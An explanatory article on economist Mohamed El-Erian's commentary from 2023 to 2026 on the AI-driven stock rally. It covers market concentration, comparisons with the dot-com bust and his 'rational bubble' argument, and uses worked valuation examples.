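# Mohamed El-Erian on the AI stock market boom and the risk of a bubble

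## El-Erian, the AI rally and the dot-com precedent

Mohamed El-Erian is an Egyptian-American economist and investor who ran PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond fund managers, from 2007 to 2014. Since 2023 he has commented on the rally in the shares of companies tied to artificial intelligence and whether it is a bubble. The rally began in late 2022, around the time OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, and by October 2026 the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, had almost doubled. Commentators cite as the precedent the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when investors bid up the shares of internet companies and then lost much of their money.

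### Career, interests and outlets

El-Erian studied economics at Queens' College, Cambridge, earned a doctorate at Oxford and rose to deputy director at the International Monetary Fund. He then worked at the bank Salomon Smith Barney and later headed Harvard Management Company, which invests Harvard University's endowment. At PIMCO he was chief executive and co-chief investment officer. An undated profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), *Dr Mohamed A El-Erian*, lists a part-time professorship at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, board seats at Barclays and Under Armour, and advisory work for the insurer Allianz, which owns PIMCO, and for the investment firm Gramercy. He now chairs Gramercy. His roles at Allianz and Gramercy give him an interest in the markets he comments on, because both firms make money by investing.

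Bylines differ on whether El-Erian is still president of Queens' College, Cambridge. In *Dr Mohamed A. El-Erian elected as new President*, the college gave 1 October 2020 as the start of his term. The byline on his column *Portfolio Regime Change?*, dated 17 November 2026, lists him as president, but the one on *AI is a bubble. Maybe that's OK*, his New York Times essay as reprinted by the Indian newspaper DT Next, lists him as "former president". "Former" is very probably right, because the 2026 byline looks like old text that nobody updated. It is almost word for word the one that appeared in January 2025 on his author page at Project Syndicate, which distributes commentary to newspapers.

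El-Erian writes for Project Syndicate, the Financial Times, Bloomberg Opinion and The New York Times, gives interviews to CNBC and Yahoo Finance, and posts on X. For a long time, little of this work was about AI shares. In January 2025, his Project Syndicate author page, *Mohamed A. El-Erian*, listed 175 commentaries since 2010. The five most recent were about British economic policy, the global outlook, the American election and reforming international institutions.

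Most of El-Erian's traceable comments on AI shares come from the New York Times essay, syndicated columns and broadcast interviews that other outlets wrote up. *Top economist Mohamed El-Erian warns the AI bubble will 'end in tears'* (Lichtenberg, 2025), in Fortune, covered his remarks to Yahoo Finance. *Magnificent Risk* (Mishra, 2026) covered another Yahoo conversation the following February, and *El-Erian Says AI Companies Face a Sharper Test as Market Matures* (EconoTimes, 2026) covered a CNBC interview from October. Bloomberg has published El-Erian for years, but no column there on the AI rally is traceable.

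El-Erian sets the balance between hope and warning in his own essays, but journalists choose which of his lines to quote in their articles, and warnings make better headlines. His New York Times essay ends with "Overall, we will be much better off," while the Fortune article has the word "tears" in its title.

### Bubble, fundamental value and concentration

The fundamental value of a share is the income investors expect it to produce, discounted to today. Discounting means counting a future dollar as worth less than a present one, because the investor has to wait for it and may never get it. A bubble is a rise in prices well beyond what expected earnings can justify. El-Erian similarly writes in the essay that investors in a bubble push up "valuations well beyond anything warranted by the fundamentals on the ground."

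Suppose a share will pay $5 a year for ever, starting next year, and investors want a 10% annual return. Its fundamental value is $5 divided by 0.10, or $50. If the payment instead grows by 5% a year for ever, the standard formula divides next year's payment by the required return minus the growth rate. The value is then $5 divided by 0.05, or $100.

If the share trades at $100, someone who expects no growth will think the price is double what it should be, and someone who expects 5% growth will think it fair. They can agree on every published number about the company and still disagree about whether the share is in a bubble, because they expect different growth rates and nobody can observe future growth yet. A steep price chart therefore can't show which of them is right. The share's value also depends on interest rates. If investors start to demand a return of 11% instead of 10%, the share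 with 5% growth is worth about $83, a loss of 17% without any bad news about the business.

An index is concentrated when it depends on a small number of companies. The S&P 500 weights its members by market value, so the largest firms move it most. Suppose the $100 share belongs to a company that makes up 40% of an index, and it drops to $50 because investors decide that the growth isn't coming. If nothing else moves, the index falls by 20%. If the company made up only 17% of the index, the index would fall by 8.5%. Concentration doesn't prove that there is a bubble, but it affects how much people who thought they had bought the whole market would lose if one burst.

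Those two percentages are roughly accurate. According to *It's a Concentrated World* (Carlson, 2026), the ten largest companies made up 17% of the S&P 500 in 2015 and almost 40% in September 2026. Their share was about a quarter at the end of 2022. *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?* (Greenberg, 2026) gave a record 43% for July 2026. The two recent figures are for different months, and the share also depends on whether Alphabet's two classes of shares take up one place in the top ten or two. Either figure is more than double the 2015 share. Carlson, an investment writer who is not very worried about this concentration, cites work by Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan which found that the index returned more than average while concentration was rising and less than average while it was falling.

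### The market from late 2022 to the end of 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, which covers the companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange and is weighted heavily towards technology, rose faster than the S&P 500 during the rally and fell further in the autumn of 2026.

| Close | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 4,080 | 11,468 |
| 31 December 2025 | 6,846 | 23,242 |
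| 6 October 2026 (S&P 500 record) | 7,819 | 27,600 |
| 20 November 2026 | 6,910 | 22,618 |
| 30 November 2026 | 7,345 | 24,479 |
| 4 December 2026 | 7,297 | 24,187 |

Between the first of these dates and the October record, the S&P 500 gained 92% and the Nasdaq 141%. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train and run AI models, rose far more than either index. It was worth roughly $420 billion at the end of November 2022, and passed $1 trillion in mid-2023 and $5 trillion in October 2025. On 2 October 2026 it was worth about $5.7 trillion, according to *Nvidia hits its first record since May, within $300B of $6T* (Constantin, 2026).

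Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026) noted that the shares stood at a record while their valuation was near its lowest in several years, which can happen when profits grow faster than the share price. This is probably the best single piece of evidence against a bubble, and it would have been hard to find a similar example among the internet shares of 1999. It is weaker than it looks, though, because Nvidia's profits come from other companies' spending on data centres. If that spending proves excessive and falls, the profits that make the shares look cheap will shrink too.

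Some investors were uneasy even on the day of the record. Fewer and fewer companies were producing the gains, and bond yields, which lower the fundamental value of shares when they rise, were close to their highest in more than two decades. Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, head of equities at UBS, had "strong conviction in the AI growth story" but warned that the gains were becoming more concentrated, as Xinhua reported in *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026).

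The fall came in sudden drops. ABC News' *'Gut check'* (2026) traced the first big one, a 5.5% loss in the Nasdaq on 5 November, to the midterm elections two days earlier, in which many Democrats had campaigned against AI data centres and won. The next week Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. On 20 November the S&P 500 dropped 3.7%, leaving it more than 10% below its October high, a decline investors call a correction. Troise and Veiga (2026) reported in *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026* that it was the first since March 2025. By then the Nasdaq had fallen 18% from its 6 October close and lost all of its gains for the year.

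The following Monday, Nvidia reinstated Huang and the Nasdaq rose 6.5%, its best day since April 2025. Part of the gain was surely a rebound from Friday's rout. Even so, an index of several thousand companies moved that much on a day when the main news was one man's job, which illustrates market concentration better than any percentage of market value does.

Two days later, the S&P 500 was still up 4.9% for the year, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026), and the recovery continued into the next week. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) described investors as torn between hunting for bargains and worrying about AI's costs, the corporate borrowing that funds it and its future returns. The Nasdaq finished November down only about 2.7%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into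 December* (2026) reported another 1.3% gain on December 1.

Then AI shares fell again. On 4 December Nvidia lost 7.8% after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts, and investors learned that OpenAI's annualized revenue had been flat for two months at about $50 billion, nearly 20% below the company's internal target. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) also reported that shares in Oracle, a cloud computing company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres, were at their lowest in more than three years. Unlike the November shocks, flat revenue at the best-known AI company bears directly on the growth rate in the formula. An election or a resignation can frighten investors without changing what they think AI will eventually earn. However, the OpenAI revenue data covers only two months.

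At that point the S&P 500 was 7% below its record and the Nasdaq was 12% below its 6 October close. Both were still far above their levels in late 2022, when the rally began, and the Nasdaq had more than doubled.

### The dot-com boom and bust

The dot-com boom ran from about 1995, when the browser company Netscape went public, to the spring of 2000. The Nasdaq Composite rose from around 1,000 to a closing peak of 5,048 on 10 March 2000, gaining 86% in 1999 alone. The AI rally has been much slower. At its October 2026 record, the Nasdaq stood at 2.4 times its level of almost four years earlier, whereas it rose fivefold in under five years during the dot-com boom.

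By 9 October 2002 the index had fallen 78% to 1,114, back to its 1996 level. It did not close above its old peak until April 2015. If the Nasdaq fell 78% from its level on 6 October 2026, it would be at about 6,100, a little over half its level when ChatGPT came out.

The decline took two and a half years and included some large rallies. On 3 January 2001, after the Federal Reserve unexpectedly cut interest rates, the Nasdaq rose 14%, still its largest one-day gain. It then fell another 57% from that day's close. Huang's return and the 6.5% it added to the index are therefore weak evidence about whether the fall of 2026 is over.

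Most of the internet start-ups relied on shareholders' money. Venture capital funds paid for the first years, and then the company listed on the stock market, often before it had made a profit and sometimes with hardly any sales. Investors were so keen that a start-up could raise its valuation by adding ".com" to its name, which El-Erian compares to the loose use of the AI label today. Such funding works only while new investors keep arriving. The online pet shop Pets.com raised $82.5 million when it listed in February 2000 and announced in November that it was closing.

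The telecommunications companies, which laid cables to carry the start-ups' expected traffic, relied much more on debt. They sold bonds and borrowed from banks, and equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers the money to buy their products. When traffic grew more slowly than forecast, the companies still had to repay their debts. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom, which had also falsified its accounts, followed in July in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. When a company funded by shareholders fails, the losses mostly stop with them, but a failed borrower also passes losses on to its lenders. How the companies were funded therefore mattered at least as much as how high their share prices rose, and the same is true of the AI companies now that some of the largest have begun to borrow.

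Much survived the dot-com crash. Later owners bought the cables cheaply and used them to carry broadband and video. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value, but the company survived, partly because it had sold €690 million of convertible bonds in February 2000, a month before the peak. Google, founded in 1998, was still private during the crash and listed in 2004. The people who said in 1999 that the internet would transform commerce were right, but many of them still lost a fortune because they had paid too much or picked the wrong company.

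The technology sector's share of the S&P 500 is now well above what it was in the dot-com years, according to The Business Times' *US tech stocks’ market dominance presents new risks* (2026). Unlike Pets.com, most of the companies behind that share are large and profitable. Cisco, whose equipment directs internet traffic, was also large and profitable in March 2000, when it was briefly the most valuable company in the world. It never came close to failing, but its shares did not pass their 2000 high until December 2025.

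## Dependence on a few technology firms: El-Erian's view from 2023 to mid-2025

### Comments on AI and on markets in 2023

El-Erian's first traceable comments on the AI boom were about the technology rather than share prices. On 13 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, he told CNN that AI was an "equalizer" that almost anyone can use, so it could open up opportunities for people on low incomes, especially in developing countries. He also warned that when a technology lowers a barrier to entry, "people overproduce it and overconsume it," as Business Insider's *Top economist Mohamed El-Erian is excited about AI* (2023) reported. His warning was about overuse of AI, and the article's only mention of an investor frenzy is the reporter's own.

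A year earlier he had made almost the same argument about cryptocurrencies, and that time he included prices. *‘Crypto is going through what most innovations go through’* (Lodewick, 2022) quotes him as saying that low barriers had drawn in buyers who "just saw prices going up and thought they would go forever." He added that the first round of an innovation usually goes badly, citing the steam engine and fibre optics, and that the shake-out leaves a stronger foundation. These remarks contain most of what he later said about AI shares, though in 2023 he had not yet applied them to those shares.

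In May 2023, S&P Global (2023) reported a rally in which investors were buying seven stocks (Apple, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Tesla) and selling almost everything else. There is little record of what El-Erian said about the rally that year, and his traceable comments on the market are about interest rates. ThinkAdvisor's *El-Erian* (2023) reported that in July he attributed investors' mood to the hope of a soft landing, in which inflation falls without a recession.

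In October he said he was uncomfortable in the stock market and recommended cash, which was then paying 4% to 5%, because markets "got drunk on central bank support" and had now lost it, as Pringle (2023) reported in *Top economist Mohamed El-Erian warns markets got ‘drunk on support’*. Anyone who followed this advice for long missed large gains. The S&P 500 stood at about 4,350 that day and was 80% higher at its record three years later, while cash at 5% would have earned about 16%. El-Erian did say that he expected to buy more shares eventually, so his own investments may have done better than cash.

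In January 2024, El-Erian still left AI out. In *Mohamed El-Erian sees several reasons why markets' current optimistic mood will sour*, he attributed investors' optimism mainly to the expectation that central banks would cut interest rates aggressively. He doubted that rate cuts would be enough, and thought that without major reforms the optimists would be "sorely disappointed by year's end". Investors expected the Federal Reserve to cut rates by about 1.5 percentage points. The Fed cut them by one point, and the S&P 500 still rose 23%. If rate cuts had been the market's main support, smaller cuts than expected should have hurt it, so something else probably drove much of the rise.

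### The three supports of July 2024

El-Erian gave a fuller explanation in *The Factors Behind US Investor Confidence* (2024), a Project Syndicate essay that the website Advisor Perspectives dated 26 July. He wrote that over the previous year investors had shrugged off a war in the Middle East, new American limits on technology exports to China, the prospect of higher tariffs and the weakening of centrist parties in Europe. He thought three beliefs had protected the market: faith in certain technology firms, in American economic exceptionalism and in the Fed put.

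El-Erian considered the faith in technology firms "not only understandable, but also warranted," because he expected their products to raise productivity across whole economies. But he also wrote that the enthusiasm "could culminate in a costly bubble" and that the damage might spread beyond one sector or country. Both claims can be true, as they were of the internet in 1999, but he didn't explain how to tell when the enthusiasm has gone too far. The only valuation figures in the essay are for Nvidia, whose market value had risen more than tenfold from its low in late 2022, and he gave no profit figures to compare them with.

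Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, had made such a comparison for the largest companies a few weeks earlier. The top ten made up 35% of the value of the S&P 500 but only 23% of its earnings, Fortune (2024) reported. Investors were therefore paying about 1.8 times as much for a dollar of the top ten's earnings as for a dollar of the other companies' earnings. If the others traded at 20 times their earnings, the top ten would trade at 36 times theirs. If companies also paid out all their earnings and investors wanted a 10% return, the formula for fundamental value would imply that earnings grew for ever at 5% a year for the others and 7.2% for the top ten. Nothing grows that fast for ever, so investors were betting on several years of much faster growth. Sløk concluded that the index looked more vulnerable than it had in decades.

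The second belief is American economic exceptionalism, the idea that the American economy and its markets will keep outperforming those of other rich countries. El-Erian thought it was coming under pressure. Consumer spending was holding up overall, but poorer households and small businesses were struggling, and the unemployment rate had started to worry him.

The Fed put takes its name from the put option, a contract that lets its owner sell an asset at a fixed price however far the market falls. The Fed has signed no such contract, but investors infer similar protection from its actions after the 2008 crash, after the smaller fall in share prices in late 2018 and during the COVID-19 pandemic. They expect it to loosen policy quickly the next time markets drop. If they feel protected, they demand less compensation for risk, so the belief can raise prices long before the Fed acts.

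El-Erian argued that with the first two beliefs under pressure, the market depended more on the third. The share from the earlier example, which pays $5 next year, shows why. With 5% growth and a required return of 10%, it is worth $100. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4%, because AI disappoints or the economy slows, its value drops to about $83. If easier policy then lowers the required return to 9%, the value returns to $100. If the required return rises to 11% instead, the share is worth only about $71. The Fed sets short-term interest rates but has much less control over the return that investors demand on shares, so a real rescue would be less exact than in this example.

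The three beliefs also depend on one another, so they could easily fail together, which makes the market less safe than it would be with three independent supports. El-Erian warned that if the Fed kept policy too tight, it would damage employment and growth and so weaken the other two beliefs. He thought confidence in the Fed put was warranted only if the Fed cut rates within two months and stopped insisting on getting inflation back to 2% as soon as possible.

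The Fed might not be able to do much to support technology shares if AI itself disappointed. El-Erian's examples begin in 2008, but 2001 is less reassuring. The Fed cut its main rate eleven times that year, from 6.5% to 1.75%, and technology shares kept falling well into 2002. Lower rates help a company that has to refinance its debts, but they can't make up for a lack of customers. By May 2026, El-Erian himself thought the Fed's protection was fading, according to Fortune (2026).

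### The August 2024 sell-off

Investors tested the Fed put within days. After weak American employment figures, El-Erian told Bloomberg TV that he worried the country might lose its economic exceptionalism "because of a policy mistake," Fortune (2024) reported. Share prices fell around the world on Monday 5 August, and some investors and economists called for an emergency rate cut. El-Erian opposed one, Daniel (2024) reported in *The Fed can’t be bullied into an emergency rate cut*. Later that month he thought traders were expecting too many cuts, according to Johnson (2024) in *Top economist Mohamed El-Erian says traders are too aggressive on Fed rate*.

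So he wanted lower rates soon, but he did not want the Fed to rush because of one bad Monday in the market. An emergency cut would have confirmed to investors that they had a put. On 18 September, within El-Erian's two months, the Fed cut rates by half a point, and the next day the S&P 500 closed at a record. That fits his account but isn't strong evidence for it, since the economy also turned out to be in better shape than many people had feared in early August.

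### The Nvidia posts

El-Erian posted about Nvidia on X before and after the July essay. On 18 June 2024, the day Nvidia became the world's most valuable company, he called its rise an "amazing, and once unthinkable phenomenon" and connected it to a once-in-a-generation technological transformation, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia's Rise To Surpass Microsoft And Apple As World's Most Valuable Company*. His admiration is consistent with his view that the enthusiasm was warranted, but he did not say in the post whether the shares were worth their price.

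El-Erian's post of 28 August is easier to misread. He wrote that "market chatter these days" suggested adding "at least for now, don't fight Nvidia" to "don't fight the Fed", the old market advice not to bet against the direction of monetary policy. He himself said only that Nvidia's actions, like the Fed's, greatly affect markets. Benzinga's *'Don't Fight Nvidia' Or The Fed, Says Mohamed El-Erian* (2024), an article generated with the software Benzinga Neuro and then edited, attributed the slogan to him in its headline without mentioning the market chatter.

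The post describes how much the market depends on Nvidia, without endorsing that dependence or recommending the company's shares. If anything, the comparison with the Fed should make an investor nervous. The Fed has a legal duty to pursue stable prices and maximum employment, and it can cut rates when markets are in trouble. Nvidia has no such duty, and if its customers stop buying chips, it will be in trouble at the same time as everyone else.

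The comparison was also a bit strong for that week. Nvidia reported quarterly results on the evening of the 28th, and its shares fell 6.4% the next day even though the results beat expectations. The S&P 500 closed almost unchanged because gains in other stocks offset the loss.

### Forecasts for 2025

El-Erian barely mentioned technology shares in his forecasts for 2025. In *Mohamed El-Erian offers his predictions for the new year* (December 2024), he expected the American economy to keep outperforming other major economies, with somewhat slower growth and stubborn inflation. He thought the range of possible outcomes had widened in both directions. He mentioned AI once, in a list of innovations that could turn out better than expected, alongside life sciences, food security, health care and defence. He did not mention the market's dependence on a few firms as a risk.

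In January he told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the world economy was running on a single engine, the United States. He predicted that American shares would again beat those of most other advanced economies, and he named policy mistakes as the main risk, followed by geopolitical instability, according to Asia Business Daily's *El-Erian* (2025).

The first big shock of the year came on 27 January, when Nvidia lost 17% of its value, almost $600 billion, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that it said had been cheap to train. The S&P 500 fell only 1.5%. The main risk El-Erian had identified came in April, when President Trump announced sweeping tariffs and the index sank to almost 19% below its February high.

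Fortune (2025) reported that by July he put the American outlook at "50-50". He thought investors had entered the year 80% confident of a "Reagan moment", a strong expansion like that of the 1980s rather than the stagflation of the Carter years. That confidence had dropped below 50% in April and then recovered to about 70%. He found such swings odd in a large, mature economy and thought American markets were behaving in some ways like those of a developing country.

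He was right about policy but wrong about relative returns. The S&P 500 gained 16% in 2025, while the main share indexes of Britain, Germany and Japan all gained more than 20%. He also forecast that the yield on ten-year American government bonds would trade mostly between 4.75% and 5%, but it spent only a few days in that range. Such errors are ordinary for a one-year forecast, but they suggest some caution about how precisely anyone, including El-Erian, can time a turn in the market.

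### The Financial Times column of August 2025

El-Erian returned to technology shares at the start of August 2025, in the Financial Times article *Reasons for caution amid America's triumphant market surge*. The S&P 500 had just closed at its fifteenth record of the year. He wrote that investors were comfortable with the idea that technology firms had an exceptional "trifecta" of solid earnings, easy access to funding and very promising innovations, and that this would protect their valuations from forces such as tariffs. He didn't dispute the three strengths, but he doubted that they were enough protection.

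This time he gave figures, the broadest of which was the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE), which divides an index's price by its average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years. It was just under 40, more than twice its long-term average and close to its dot-com peak of 44. The S&P 500 also traded at 22 times the earnings analysts expected for the coming year, and the stock market's total value was at a record relative to the size of the economy. The dividend yield, which is the annual dividend as a percentage of the share price, had fallen to almost 1%.

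CAPE is the most alarming of these figures and probably the easiest to dispute. When profits have grown fast, their ten-year average is well below current profits, so the ratio looks high even if the price is reasonable. The ratio of price to expected earnings avoids that problem, but it relies on analysts' forecasts, which are often too optimistic near a peak. At 22 times expected earnings, $100 of shares represented about $4.50 of expected annual profit, while $100 of ten-year government bonds paid about $4.40 a year with far less risk, so buyers of shares were counting on growth. El-Erian cautioned that no single measure is reliable and put more weight on how many of them pointed the same way.

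He described two replies to these warnings. Some investors follow the saying "the trend is your friend" and keep taking risks until they see clear evidence of a turn, but by then prices may have fallen a long way. Others rely on what the economist Nouriel Roubini calls "tech trumps all", the view that dynamic, well-funded technology firms will justify ever-higher valuations. This is a much better argument, and whether it is correct depends on how AI affects the rest of the economy.

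El-Erian expected more exciting discoveries in AI, but he thought the strongest force that could push valuations higher was diffusion, the spread of existing AI into everyday work. A better model may impress investors only briefly, but a hospital or an insurer can raise productivity for years by reorganising its work around an existing one. Even then, the gains may go to the hospital's patients or the insurer's shareholders, and investors in AI suppliers benefit only if the suppliers keep some of them.

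He weighed diffusion against two dangers, both of which come from governments. Heavy public debt could push up interest rates and bond yields, and the new tariffs could turn into a trade war. He did not list excessive spending on data centres or the possibility that AI companies would never earn enough to pay for it.

The three beliefs of 2024 had also changed. He wrote that investors were still betting on American exceptionalism, but now on the country's companies and much less on its government, while gold, which people buy when they are worried, kept setting records. His argument no longer included the Fed put. A year earlier he had thought the market's durability depended increasingly on the central bank. Now it depended more on the companies, although he noted that shares outside the well-known technology companies had also done respectably.

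Other investors said there was a bubble before El-Erian did. In August 2024, the hedge fund Elliott placed Nvidia in "bubble land" (Hetzner, 2024, *Tech stocks take a pounding as hedge fund Elliott warns AI trades*). That December, Ruchir Sharma, chair of the investment firm Rockefeller International, saw an enormous bubble in American markets as a whole (Ma, 2024, *‘The mother of all bubbles’ in the U.S. is sucking money away*). Nvidia's market value more than doubled between Elliott's warning and October 2026, so anyone who sold because of the warning missed a large gain. El-Erian had gone no further than "could culminate in a costly bubble", and in the August 2025 column he used the word only for the dot-com years. He first said that AI was in a bubble in October 2025, when he called it a rational one.

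## The "rational bubble" argument

### The statements of October and November 2025

El-Erian called AI a "rational bubble" at least five times in a month. The earliest traceable use was on CNBC on 20 October 2025, when he said investors were throwing a lot of money at competing AI companies "because the promise is so huge." He approved of this, and thought the American economy would not be outperforming the rest of the world without AI. But he expected only "a handful of winners", so some of the investment would "result in tears", ThinkAdvisor reported.

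He repeated the phrase on 28 October in an interview with Barron's (*Mohamed El-Erian*, 2025). Late that month he compared AI to electricity in another CNBC appearance. He said some AI shares had reasonable valuations but had pulled up others "that I think will end up in tears", according to Asianet Newsable. In November he told Yahoo Finance that he had reached this conclusion with Michael Spence, who shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics. Spence also used the phrase at a conference in China that month (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

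El-Erian predicted that some investors would lose money in a boom that he thought was creating a lot of value overall. Some headlines made this sound like a forecast for the whole boom. Fortune wrote in its headline that he had warned the AI bubble would "end in tears", but Lichtenberg's article quoted him as saying only "there will be tears". On CNBC, he had called the boom "good news" for the economy in the same sentence in which he mentioned tears.

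El-Erian makes the argument most fully in his New York Times essay of 20 November, which credits the phrase "rational bubble" to conversations with Spence. Nvidia had reported quarterly revenue of $57 billion the evening before, and El-Erian cited these "blowout" results as a sign that investors' excitement was justified. By the end of the day, Nvidia's shares had lost their post-results gain. Analysts pointed out that strong demand for chips doesn't show whether the data centres will pay off, according to Semafor's *Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2025).

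### The premises of the essay

El-Erian's argument starts with AI's potential as a general-purpose technology, one that changes most of the economy. He thinks it could matter as much as electricity. It would make existing work more efficient and lead to discoveries, particularly in health and education. The economy could then grow faster without causing inflation, and a larger economy would make it easier to deal with public debt, climate change and inequality. He bases this optimism on what AI could already do in November 2025, so it doesn't depend on anyone building artificial general intelligence.

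His next premise is that a few investments can return a thousand times the money put in, and he thinks some AI investments "almost certainly will." If so, it is rational to risk losing everything on several others. He compares the companies to racehorses. Only a handful will win and the rest may be "destined for the glue factory", but the race will produce innovations that leave many people better off.

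El-Erian defends two conclusions, one about investors and one about society, and either could be true without the other. Society can gain from a technology whose investors lost money because they paid too much, and investors can get rich from a company that does little for anyone else. The thousandfold returns support only the conclusion about investors, and the gains in health, education and productivity support only the one about society.

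He also admits that two biases push investment up. Investors believe that falling behind is far worse than investing too much, and they fear missing out. He still calls the result "a calculated portfolio play". That is a generous way to describe investment driven partly by fear, although the belief about falling behind may well be correct for a company like Google, whose main business AI could replace.

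### A worked example

Suppose an investor puts $1 into each of 100 start-ups. Each has a 1-in-500 chance of returning $1,000 and otherwise returns nothing. The average return on each dollar is $1,000 divided by 500, or $2, so the $100 portfolio pays back $200 on average. If the start-ups succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.998 to the 100th power, or about 82%. There is a 16% chance of exactly one winner, which turns the $100 into $1,000, and a chance of just under 2% of more than one.

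So an investor can make an excellent bet and still probably lose everything. Spreading the money more widely improves the odds, but an investor needs 347 stakes for a better than even chance of picking at least one winner.

The bet is excellent only at the right price. If enthusiasm makes the start-ups ten times as expensive, the same successes return only a hundred times the stake, and the $100 portfolio pays back $20 on average, even though the technology hasn't changed. El-Erian gives no odds or entry prices in the essay, so readers can't work out which case is closer to the AI market.

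The phrase "rational bubble" is also puzzling. If the stakes pay back double on average, they are cheap, and cheap assets aren't in a bubble by El-Erian's own definition, which requires valuations well beyond the fundamentals. The most charitable reading is that he is describing two groups of companies. Some are good bets that will mostly fail, and people will call the money wasted afterwards. Others are in an ordinary, irrational bubble, overpriced because the excitement has spread. He writes that surging AI shares have pulled many other companies up with them, partly through index funds and partly because buyers "often venture to areas they insufficiently understand."

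### What would burst it

El-Erian expects the bubble to pop, though "not because investors are overestimating AI". He expects three other things to cause it.

One is the cost of the competition among the companies that build the leading models. They need scarce engineers, huge data centres and a lot of energy, and not all of them can win. Google and Microsoft can pay from their other businesses, but weaker rivals will depend on debt or circular financing that he thinks won't last.

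Another is AI-washing, in which a company puts an AI label on an ordinary service to attract less informed investors. El-Erian compares this to companies adopting ".com" names. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, found that the shares of companies that announced such a name gained about 74% more than expected over the ten days around the announcement. How much the company had to do with the internet made little difference. They found no sign that the gains faded afterwards, but the name changes they studied came before the crash.

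The last cause is an outside shock, such as new regulation, bad actors, a break in the international supply chain or "a lack of widespread AI adoption." Weak adoption doesn't belong on this list, because if businesses use AI much less than investors expected, then investors overestimated it, or at least how soon it would make money. El-Erian can fairly reply that the technology may be as good as people think while companies are slow to use it, but slow adoption also lowers a share's fundamental value. At a 10% required return, $100 of profit in five years is worth $62 today, and the same profit in ten years only $39.

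The whole argument therefore depends on AI being widely adopted. In the Yahoo Finance interview, El-Erian complained that the United States, unlike China and the United Arab Emirates, had no comprehensive policy for getting AI into workplaces. He also thought companies saw AI mainly as a way to cut costs, when its real promise lay in making their workers more productive. Spence expects the economic effects to come slowly, because companies have to experiment, teach new skills and reorganise.

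The early evidence was not encouraging. Less than a week after El-Erian's essay, The Economist described business adoption of AI as flatlining in recent surveys. *We May Be in a 'Rational Bubble'* (Jayakumar, 2025) listed that article next to El-Erian's. In a later column, El-Erian judged that AI had spread very broadly but not deeply, with much of the potential productivity still untapped, according to the summary above *Mohamed El-Erian finds that while diffusion of AI has been very broad*.

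### The textbook sense

Economists had been using the term "rational bubble" for decades before El-Erian and Spence, with a different meaning. In the textbook sense, investors knowingly pay more than an asset's fundamental value because they expect to sell it to someone else for even more. The Reserve Bank of Australia's survey *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation* sets out the theory. If b(t) is the excess of the price over fundamental value at time t, and r is the return investors require, the bubble has to satisfy

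E[b(t+1)] = (1 + r) b(t),

where E means the expected value. The excess pays no income, so it has to grow at the required rate on average, or investors would be better off putting their money elsewhere.

Suppose a share is worth $100 on its fundamentals and trades at $120, so the bubble, b, is $20. Investors require a return of 5% a year, so b must average $21 next year. If there is a 20% chance each year that the bubble collapses to nothing, b must reach $21 divided by 0.8, or $26.25, if it survives. That is growth of 31.25%, and the bubble must grow this fast in every year it survives. It has a 33% chance of lasting five years, when it would be about $78, and an 11% chance of lasting ten, when it would be about $303. Investors can be certain that the bubble will collapse and still hold the share, because they don't know when it will happen and the growth compensates them for the risk.

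The theory also puts tight limits on such bubbles. An asset with a known final date and value can't have one, because nobody will overpay just before the end, so nobody will overpay just before that, and so on back to the present. New buyers must keep arriving with enough money, which in the standard model requires the economy to grow faster than the interest rate. A bubble also can't start from zero. Because b can never be negative, it is certain to be zero next year if its expected value is zero. Taken literally, the theory implies that a bubble in Nvidia's shares would have had to exist since the company listed in 1999, so ChatGPT could not have started it.

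In El-Erian's argument, investors can earn their return from the profits of the few winners without ever selling their shares, so the argument holds only if some companies succeed spectacularly. It doesn't rely on the mechanism of a textbook bubble, in which investors need someone to sell to and buying can make sense even if the company will never succeed.

Hirano, Kishi and Toda (2025), in *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles*, bring the two senses closer together. In the simplest version of their model, young people save a fixed fraction of their income by buying shares, so share prices rise in line with incomes. While a new technology makes incomes grow faster than dividends, share prices do too, and under certain conditions a bubble is the only possible outcome. Everyone knows that the bubble will collapse when the technology matures, but nobody knows when that will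 happen. In the fuller version, start-ups that sell shares at bubble prices hire more researchers, and the knowledge those researchers produce stays useful after the crash.

This is a textbook bubble that ends well, as in El-Erian's account, so his optimism is at least coherent. But it doesn't show that AI is such a case. The result for the fuller model assumes that investors are more tolerant of risk than many economists think people are.

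Statisticians test for textbook bubbles by looking for explosive growth, in which a price builds on itself faster than a random walk would. Sarkar and Wells (2026) designed a version of this test that is less likely to mistake a volatile price for an explosive one. In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, they found widespread exuberance among twelve technology and chip companies. In the current cycle, it was strongest in Alphabet and the chipmaker TSMC. Nvidia's explosive episode ran from January to August 2024. But the test uses only prices, and Nvidia's profits were soaring too. Its shares also went on to reach new records, which doesn't usually happen after a bubble bursts.

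### The dot-com comparison

El-Erian uses the dot-com years as a warning about labels, but he also needs them to differ from the AI boom. He writes that a rational bubble takes the economy to a better place, "unlike other big speculative manias in history", and his example of a mania without staggering payoffs is the seventeenth-century tulip craze. This implies that the dot-com bubble was irrational, but it was rational by his own test, because the internet did take the economy to a better place and the cables outlived the companies that laid them.

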